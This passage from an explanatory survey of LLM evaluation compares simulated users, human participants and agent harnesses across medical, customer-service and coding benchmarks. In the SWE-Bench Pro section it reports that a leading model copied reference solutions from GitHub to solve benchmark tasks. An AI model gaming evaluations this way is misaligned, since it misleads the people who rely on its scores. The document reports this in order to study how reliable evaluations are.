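GPT-5.6 Luna solved fewer problems than GLM-5.3-Flash but confirmed correct work far more often. The high scores for locating errors may overstate that ability, because the planted error was always in the first step. A model that marked every solution wrong at the first step would have scored 100% on locating errors and 0% on confirming correct work.

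## Who asks the questions: scripts, simulated users and people

In most of the experiments on second attempts, software sent the follow-up messages by a fixed rule. When a person or a simulated user writes them, the score also depends on how well that questioner describes the problem and understands the replies.

Suppose someone with a sudden headache asks a chatbot what is wrong, and the decisive clue is a stiff neck. Let r be the chance that the person mentions the clue, m₁ and m₀ the model's chances of naming the right illness with and without it, and u the chance that the person accepts a right answer. Leaving aside people who would have known the answer anyway, the person ends up right with probability

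$$u\,[\,r\,m_1+(1-r)\,m_0\,]$$

With r = 0.7, m₁ = 0.9, m₀ = 0.2 and u = 0.8, the result is 55%, although the model scores 90% when it gets the complete description. Improving that score to 100% would raise the result only to 61%, a gain of less than 6 points.

A fixed script is the cheapest way to question a model and the easiest to repeat, because it sends the same messages to every model. But if the model asks whether the user has a stiff neck, the script sends its next message whether or not it answers the question.

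A simulated user can answer that question cheaply. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 play both the customer and the agent in customer-service tasks. Each task cost about 6 cents for the customer and 9 cents for the agent. Anyone can rerun the same prompt while the model remains available, though the replies may vary.

People cost more, but the payments are modest. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid participants $5 to answer 13 questions, plus 10 cents for each right answer. Time is the bigger obstacle. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) estimate that their software can run 10,000 simulated consultations in two to three days, whereas people playing the patients would need about 500 hours, not counting recruitment. Each new model also needs new participants, because someone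 who has already worked through a question can't approach it afresh.

### The same medical cases, written out and in conversation

Medical exams supply cases with a complete written summary and a known diagnosis. A doctor would normally have to ask for many of the facts in the summary, so researchers can test a model on the same case either by giving it the full summary or by having it ask questions.

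Johri and colleagues did this with 2,000 cases in a framework called CRAFT-MD. One model played a patient who knew the case and answered in everyday language, and the model under test asked questions until it was ready to give a diagnosis. In another condition, the software rewrote the finished conversation as a single paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. In a fourth condition, the model under test received the patient's opening description and could not ask questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

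| Model and answer format | Written case | Conversation | Conversation as a summary | Opening description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four options | 82.0 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5, four options | 65.7 | 46.7 | 50.7 | 43.5 |
| Mistral-v2-7b, four options | 63.7 | 42.6 | 51.3 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, four options | 39.5 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4, no options | 48.6 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 13.3 |

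With four options, GPT-4's accuracy fell 19.3 points in conversation. The summary contains the same facts as the conversation, so only 4.2 of those points come from having the facts scattered over several turns. The other 15.1 come mostly from facts that never came up, and perhaps partly from the patient's less precise wording. Without options, missing facts and perhaps less precise wording accounted for nearly the whole loss. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user was always willing to reveal the whole task eventually, so the models lost accuracy for other reasons.

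Answer options also make the benefit of follow-up questions look smaller. When GPT-4 could ask them, its accuracy nearly doubled without options, from 13.3% to 26.4%, but rose by only about a fifth with options. These models are several generations old. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* later applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board questions and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

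*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,387 cases without answer options. The researchers turned each case into a record with 24 fields, such as symptoms, medication and family history. In the single-turn condition, the model received the whole record. In the multi-turn condition, it received only a short note with examination findings and had up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient, played by DeepSeek-Chat. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of three physicians, then used it to judge whether the final diagnoses were right.

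Every model scored 13 to 39 points lower in conversation. The last column below gives the share of the record's filled-in fields that the model uncovered by asking questions.

| Model | Whole record | Conversation | Fields brought out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0 | 41.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 31.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
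| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.3 | 36.4 | 11.6 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 19.8 | 24.0 |

The change of protocol also changed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points ahead of MiniMax-M2.5 when given the whole record but 12 points behind it in conversation, even though Claude collected far more facts. In a sample of 943 wrong diagnoses by three other models, the most common fault (40%) was a vague or hedged answer when the model had enough evidence. In 30%, the model had never asked the decisive questions.

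The simulated patient revealed enough for a good questioner to do much better than five of the models. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 of the cases and got 48% right on average in about 7 turns, compared with 27% in about 12 turns for those models. However, Kimi-K2.5, the best model in the main test, was not among the five, and nobody measured how well the physicians would have done with the written records.

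The way the patient talked also affected accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and varied the patient's education, fluency, occupation and mood. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher with the most educated patient than with the least educated. One patient with heart failure talked vaguely about eating too much salt, and the model suggested a stomach complaint. When a better-informed version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked the right questions.

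Changing which model played the patient had much less effect. With GPT-4o as the doctor, accuracy on 100 cases was 30% with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. All three had strict instructions to answer only from the record, which probably kept their answers similar. The check used only one doctor model, so it can't show whether the ranking of doctor models would stay the same with a different patient model.

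### When members of the public use the model

In these tests, the model asks the questions and makes the diagnosis, but people who consult a chatbot about their health decide what to tell it and how much of its answer to believe.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations as if they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

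| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

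The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times their odds of naming relevant conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition 18 to 32 percentage points less often in conversation than when they had the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms. The participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

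Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were right, so participants were hardly better at picking out the correct suggestions than someone choosing at random.

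The scoring may exaggerate the gap. A list counted as right if it contained any one relevant condition, so a model that lists more has more chances to be right, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants also had no real symptoms to describe, and the experiment took place in 2024, so its exact figures don't apply to current chatbots. But the comparison with the control group doesn't depend on how the models did alone, and it shows no benefit from using them.

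### Benchmark questions as conversations with people

Chang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 396 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, with 650 participants in the main study. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Some participants could use the model straight away, and others had to try each question alone first.

The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a human user. In one version, the model could reply only with a letter. In another, it answered freely and a program extracted its choice. The table compares this free-answer score with the results of people who could use the model straight away, both in percent.

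| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 9 when people used the models, and to 5 when they had tried the questions first. People using GPT-4o were usually less accurate than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama sometimes corrected its mistakes. Participants scored 79% on the moral scenarios before using Llama, so it probably didn't help them there.

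Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations with GPT-4o, the stronger model, about questions that it always got right on its own but the participant got wrong. In only 36% of them, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the participant did not submit it. In the rest, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the participant had left out part of the question or asked a different one.

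The researchers made such changes more likely by preventing participants from copying and pasting the question. They wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on the screen. The model-alone score may be a better guide for a student who can paste in a worksheet.

People also answered more accurately overall with the models' help. Those who first answered alone then corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the model and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Bean and colleagues found no such benefit, perhaps because their control group could search the web, whereas Chang and colleagues' participants had to work alone.

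### An agent's tasks with and without a user

An agent that helps customers may have to persuade them to do part of the work. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, a simulated customer's phone doesn't work properly, and the agent can change the customer's account but not the phone's settings. So the agent has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, for example, and then check whether that helped.

Barres and colleagues also ran the 114 tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and letting it operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with the customer and 18 points more without. o4-mini solved 42% with the customer and 25 points more without.

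Some of the difference may come from a clearer description of the task rather than the customer's absence, because the written summary also states what counts as success. Reasoning was a separate obstacle. The agent's score also rose when it received the correct sequence of steps but still had to guide the customer through them, and the gain was larger for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes, which human reviewers found in 40% of conversations in the benchmark's retail tasks and 47% in its airline tasks. These mistakes made the task impossible in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations, so even a perfect agent would fail about one task in eight. In the telecom tasks, where the phone's software limits what the customer can do, the reviewers found mistakes in 16% of conversations and mistakes that made the task impossible in 6%.

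### Changing the simulated user

The choice of simulated user can change an agent's score considerably. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model playing the user, and the average score ranged from 64% to 80%. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to 9 points on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

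Changing the model that plays the user can affect assistants' scores more than their ranking. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), assistants offered help without being asked, and simulated users accepted or declined. Users accepted 49.5% of Claude's offers when Claude played the user and about 80% when GPT-5-mini or a small Qwen model did. Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the four assistants with every simulated user.

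That study found no sign that simulated users favour their own model, but *EIBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, did. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as simulators, each scored itself higher than the other did. With those scores removed, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Their correlations with a human ranking were 0.82 and 0.70, so two simulators can agree more with each other than with people.

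The largest direct comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which 31 simulated users and 451 people worked with the same agent on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users varied less than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

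An evaluator who looks only at the agent's score can easily miss such behaviour by the simulated user. In *UserProxyBench*, the most common fault was revealing information too early, but the agent's success rate was only 4 points lower when this happened. When the simulated user strayed from its goal, the success rate was 52 points lower. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7% with each of two simulated users, although one behaved properly in 74% of conversations and the other in 47%. Early disclosure would probably matter more in a medical interview, where getting the information is much of the task.

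Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would make simulated results match human ones. The match was poorest for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with under 34.5% for people. Their choices also varied far too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

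A simulated user can be unrealistic and still rank agents correctly, which is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which agent is best. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore compares the rankings from simulated and real users using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by all pairs. Four agents form six pairs, so if the two rankings disagree on one pair, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the study's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, and any bias in its labels could make the two rankings agree more than they should.

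### Predicting results with people from a model-alone score

A model-alone score measures how well the model does when given a complete description of the task. It is not an upper limit on what people can achieve with the model. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o did better than the model's own free-text answers on 15% of the questions and worse on 57%. People using Llama did better on 44% and worse on 39%.

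The score also poorly predicts which questions people will get right. Across questions, GPT-4o's or Llama's free-answer accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using the model. The correlation would have been about 0.9 if the two accuracies had differed only by chance. Adding people's accuracy without a model raised it to 0.63 at best. In Bean and colleagues' study, models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

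The format in which a model answers when tested alone strongly affects how well its score predicts the results of people using it. In ChatBench, scores from letter-only replies differed from people's results by 21 percentage points on average, and scores from free answers differed by 10. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% with letter-only replies and 85% with free answers, while people using it scored 70%.

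A simulated user doesn't necessarily predict the accuracy of real people better than the model-alone score does. Chang and colleagues compared several methods on 159 held-out questions. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with real people's accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
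| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user made too few of the mistakes that people make, and it predicted their results less well than asking the model the question directly. Training fixed much of this, but the improvement over the free-answer score was small for Llama. The training also required conversations with hundreds of people, and Chang and colleagues tested the trained simulator only on the same five subjects.

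## How much the agent harness moves the score

An agent working alone on a long task gets most of its messages from the harness, not a user. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness changes its score. In one controlled experiment, most of the variation in average scores came from the harness. In another, the model accounted for about nine times as much variance as the harness.

### The agent loop

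Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes when a date is missing. The harness puts the instructions, the tool descriptions and the bug report into a prompt. The model generates a command, such as a search for the function that reads dates. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the history and builds the next prompt. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. Software tests then determine whether the fix works.

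In simplified form, *MedicalHarness* describes one pass through the loop as

$$s_t\;\xrightarrow{\text{harness}}\;c_t\;\xrightarrow{\text{model}}\;a_t\;\xrightarrow{\text{harness}}\;s_{t+1}$$

Here s_t is the state of the task at step t (the history, the files and the remaining budget), c_t is the context and a_t is the model's action. The model is responsible only for the middle arrow, so the harness can affect the run at several points:

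- Context: the harness selects what the model gets to read. *MedicalHarness* includes questions about patient histories that are too long for the context window. Gemma 4 26B answered 49% of them correctly with a harness called ZeroClaw and 77% with Codex.
- Tools: mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and kills any command after 30 seconds. OpenCode adds tools for reading, searching and editing files, and has no such time limit.
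- Parsing: the harness has to turn the model's text into an action. If the model leaves out a bracket, one harness asks again and another counts a failed step.
- Retries: after a network error, the harness can repeat the command itself, describe the problem to the model, or just pass on the raw output.
- Stopping: the harness sets the limits and may check the work before accepting it. In *MedicalHarness*, harnesses usually differed more in how often the model gave an answer at all than in how well it did on the questions it answered either way.

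A harness can do so much of the task that the choice of model barely affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left decisions about those steps to the model and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, which the original scoring had not done. With both changes, eight models scored between 0 and 97.4. Making only one of the changes did not separate the models.

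### The claim that the harness can outweigh the model

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller of a feedback loop. The model gets information about the task only through the harness, so it can't react to a failed command until the harness reports the failure. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't change how quickly the harness reports them or how much of the task stays in the context.

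From this they predict that harnesses will often matter as much as models, or more. They limit the claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. To test it, they define two variances:

$$HV(M)=\text{Var}_H[B(M,H)],\qquad MV(H)=\text{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

HV is how much one model's score varies across harnesses, and MV is how much scores vary across models using the same harness.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
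|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 54 | 58 | 56 |
| Average | 52 | 64 | 58 |

Model B leads by 4 points with harness 1 and trails by 12 with harness 2. The variance of the four scores is 56, which splits into three parts. The models' averages lie 2 points either side of the overall mean of 58, which contributes 2² = 4. The harnesses' averages lie 6 points either side, which contributes 6² = 36. From these averages alone, model A would score 58 + 2 − 6 = 54 with harness 1, but it scores 50. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 4 points, so the interaction between model and harness contributes 4² = 16.

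Changing the harness can reverse a ranking only if it changes different models' scores by different amounts, because adding the same number of points to every model's score leaves the order unchanged.

HV is 100 for model A and 4 for model B, an average of 52. MV is 4 with harness 1 and 36 with harness 2, an average of 20. Both averages include 16 from the interaction between model and harness (52 = 36 + 16 and 20 = 4 + 16). *MedicalHarness* proves that the interaction counts towards both averages in any complete grid. The ratio of HV to MV, here 2.6, therefore shows whether the harness or the model matters more, but it understates how much more. Without the interaction, the ratio would be 36/4, or 9.

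### The evidence for large effects

Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised old steps, retried failed calls and gave structured error messages. The full harness also had the agent check its work at every step, and could return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

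| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average HV was 18.5 and average MV was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance in these nine scores, the model for 3% and the interaction for the rest, using the same split as in the invented example.

The researchers count six ranking reversals among nine possible comparisons, but three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which amounts to one task in one of the two runs. There is much stronger evidence that the harness affects scores, since all three models improved at every step, by 8.5 to 13 points in total.

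Zhang and colleagues also cite published scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with SEAL, the standard harness from the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9 points separating the six leading models with SEAL. They took these figures from a leaderboard page by Morph, which sells WarpGrep, a search tool for coding agents. They cite the same page as evidence that adding WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a result in which Morph had a commercial interest.

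Some of the 9.5 points could also come from access to the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with web tools makes such copying easier, but nobody has shown that it happened in either of the Opus 4.5 runs.

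The largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose researchers themselves ran the same models with several harnesses. On 50 software repairs, GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-agent, a harness for software work, and 12% with HAL's general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and 34%, respectively. These gaps are as large as some harness gaps on ARC-AGI-3, but they are between a specialised harness and a general one.

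Two more examples come from teams trying to raise a score. On Terminal-Bench 2, an automated search for a better harness raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%, according to the search's developers. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, raised another agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing its prompt, its checks and the software between model and tools.

### The evidence for small effects

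*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three finished, open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The instructions were nearly identical, but each harness kept its own tools and way of handling context.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
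| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 and 1.5 million |

Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

The reported token gap is probably much too large. Goose's figures for Qwen work out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is too few if the model received its instructions, tool descriptions and history again at every turn, so Goose's counter may leave out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two harnesses with up to ten models and found a far smaller gap, with Goose using 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode using 331,000.

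Differences of two or three times look more typical. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the Pi harness and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much with Nanobot as with OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks.

Dan and colleagues also ran three models with three harnesses on the 642 tasks of the revised SWE-Bench Pro.

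| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness made little difference to the two stronger models, but Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points across harnesses. In the individual pass-or-fail results, Dan and colleagues attributed 32% of the variance to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the harness and 0.4% to the interaction. None of these explained the other 65%, which includes luck.

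The harness also made little difference to scores outside programming. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 investment-banking tasks that take a person five hours on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 with three harnesses, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Running time varied more. GPT-5.2 took about 1,770 seconds per task with OpenHands and 980 with OpenCode.

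### Why the studies disagree

The 0.3% and the ratio of 7.8 are on different scales because Dan and colleagues split the variance of single results, which depend mostly on the task and on luck, while Zhang and colleagues split the variance of averages. The average score in Zhang and colleagues' grid is 58.1%, so the single results behind it have a variance of 0.581 × 0.419, or about 2,434 squared percentage points. The harness accounts for 16.7 squared percentage points, or 0.7% of that variance, and the model for 0.6, or 0.02%.

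The harness accounts for little of the variance in both studies, 0.7% and 0.3%. The studies differ much more in the model's share, which is 0.02% in one and 2.7% in the other.

The next table puts the controlled studies on the scale Zhang and colleagues used. The ratios follow from each study's published scores, and the variances are in squared percentage points. Both include some chance variation.

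| Study | Average HV | Average MV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Yao and colleagues, without the two weakest models | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Vats and Golev | 7.6 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.5 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3.7 | 16.8 | 0.2 |
| Lau and colleagues | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the tested models range in ability. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which made a small MV likely. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which is clearly weaker than their other two models, and without it their ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.8. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range, testing eight models, from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54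 benchmarks with two harnesses each. The estimated model effects spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the harness effects. Whether the model or the harness matters more can therefore depend on whether a buyer is choosing between the top three models or deciding if a cheap model will do.

The quality of the harnesses matters as well. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness lacks features that finished products usually have, and excluding that harness reduces their ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. Their harnesses may also have lowered the models' scores by limiting each reply to 4,096 tokens and each task to 50 steps. The other controlled studies mostly compared products whose developers had already fixed the obvious problems.

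A finished harness can still perform badly with a particular model. In *Harness-Bench*, the scores of nine of the ten models each varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across seven harnesses on general office and software tasks. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. Yao and colleagues compared runs of that model and found problems with choosing tools and with resuming work after a corrected tool call.

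Stronger models' scores generally varied less across harnesses, perhaps because these models can recover from an awkward interface. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected leaderboard results that fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the harness, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

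Leaderboards tend to show larger effects than controlled runs because the entries differ in more than the harness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. But when a team resubmitted the same harness and model, the score typically moved by 5.4 points, and in one case by 23, evidently because the team had changed something in between. Teams also differ in skill and in how long they spent tuning a harness to a model, so Liu and colleagues don't interpret the gaps as effects of the harness alone.

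The benchmark limits how much the harness can change the score. On the revised SWE-Bench Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every harness, which left little room for improvement. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 41 with Pi and 45 with each of the other two harnesses, a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 on the full set. Inkling solved 21 of the 51 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode.

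Small benchmarks can also exaggerate the harness's effect. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran one model with the four harnesses built into τ-bench and found a gap of 27 points, or four tasks out of 15. When they reran one model-harness combination unchanged, its score moved by two tasks.

None of these explanations fully accounts for the banking result. Zhang and colleagues say that a controlled experiment on long tasks with comparable models would count against their claim if average MV exceeded average HV. Lau and colleagues' experiment meets that description, though it used only two models and the differences between them were small. It does not refute the claim that the harness often matters as much as the choice among similar models, because the eight stronger models in *Harness-Bench* gave a ratio of about 1. The ratio of 7.8 seems specific to the grid that produced it.

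### Different tasks solved, same average

Changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Suppose an agent attempts the same ten tasks with two harnesses. One has a good search tool, and the agent solves tasks 1 to 6, most of which involve large programs. The other allows slow commands to finish, and the agent solves tasks 5 to 10. The agent scores 60% with each harness but solves only tasks 5 and 6 with both.

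In Vats and Golev's results, OpenHands and OpenCode had the same overall pass rates with both models, but their pass rates differed by type of task. OpenHands passed 69% of the attempts at writing new programs, compared with 38% for OpenCode. OpenCode passed 75% of the attempts at fixing bugs, compared with 62% for OpenHands. There were only eight tasks of each kind, so some of these differences may be luck.

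Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used almost 30,000 runs from HAL's nine benchmarks to test whether harnesses change which tasks get solved. They separated each harness's general advantage from its advantage on particular tasks, and did the same for the models. They found that the general advantage was about equally likely to vary more between models or between harnesses. For the advantage on particular tasks, they put the probability that harnesses vary more than models at 84%. This favours the idea that harnesses change which tasks get solved, but leaves considerable doubt.

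The same analysis measures how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

Other researchers have seen model rankings reverse when the harness changes. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on hard command-line tasks with OpenHands but lost with three other harnesses, by as much as 30 points. Codex, OpenAI's own harness, never gave GPT its best score. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than MiniMax on 45 software repairs when both used Codex, but worse when both used OpenCode. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models on scientific work with both Claude Code and Codex,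 and neither harness was consistently better.

Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't remove this uncertainty. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

Here σ_M² is the variance of the lasting differences between models, σ_MA² is the variance of the interaction between model and harness, and n_a is the number of harnesses in the test. If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness or 0.67 with two. Hardy and colleagues estimate that on Online-Mind2Web, going from 300 tasks to infinitely many would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

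## Comparing models fairly and finding the most they can do

The harness can reverse a ranking, so an evaluator has to decide what a comparison is for before choosing a protocol. The purpose may be to learn which of two models is better under the same conditions, how a finished product performs in ordinary use, or what a model can do at its best.

Comparing models under the same conditions means holding the harness and the budget fixed. Testing a product means keeping the prompts, limits and tools that customers get, even if better ones exist. Finding a model's best performance means trying different prompts, tools and budgets until the score stops rising.

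### One harness, several harnesses or each developer's own

In the invented example of two models and two harnesses, model B led by 4 points with one harness and model A led by 12 with the other. An evaluator who uses one fixed harness would report only one of these results. A full grid, in which every model runs with every harness, shows both results and A's average lead of 4 points. If each developer submits its best setup, A wins 70% to 58%.

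Testing every model with the same harness takes the fewest resources, and any difference in scores comes from the models. But the ranking holds only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others.

Testing every model with every harness makes this bias visible. Zhang and colleagues say this requires at least two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, test environment, scoring script and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses also have to differ in something that could affect the results, such as how they shorten the history or report errors. A model's average score across harnesses still depends on which ones the evaluator picks, because a poor harness that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one.

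Comparing each model in its best setup comes closest to what a buyer sees, but it favours the developer that did the most tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a public harness and 72% to 75% with xAI's own. A rival model tested only with the public harness would not have the benefit of a harness tuned for it.

Existing leaderboards rank products much more reliably than the models inside them. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of rankings from nine agent benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimates ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete combinations of model and harness, and from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone.

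Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of model rankings across different kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75. Running every task cost more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100.

### Equal in turns, tokens or money

Two models given the same budget in one unit usually have different budgets in another. Turns are the least comparable unit, because each harness defines them differently and one turn can include several calls to the model. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, two harnesses stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had a 15-minute time limit and no turn limit. A 40-turn limit would have cut short 12% of OpenCode's runs with one model and 29% with the other.

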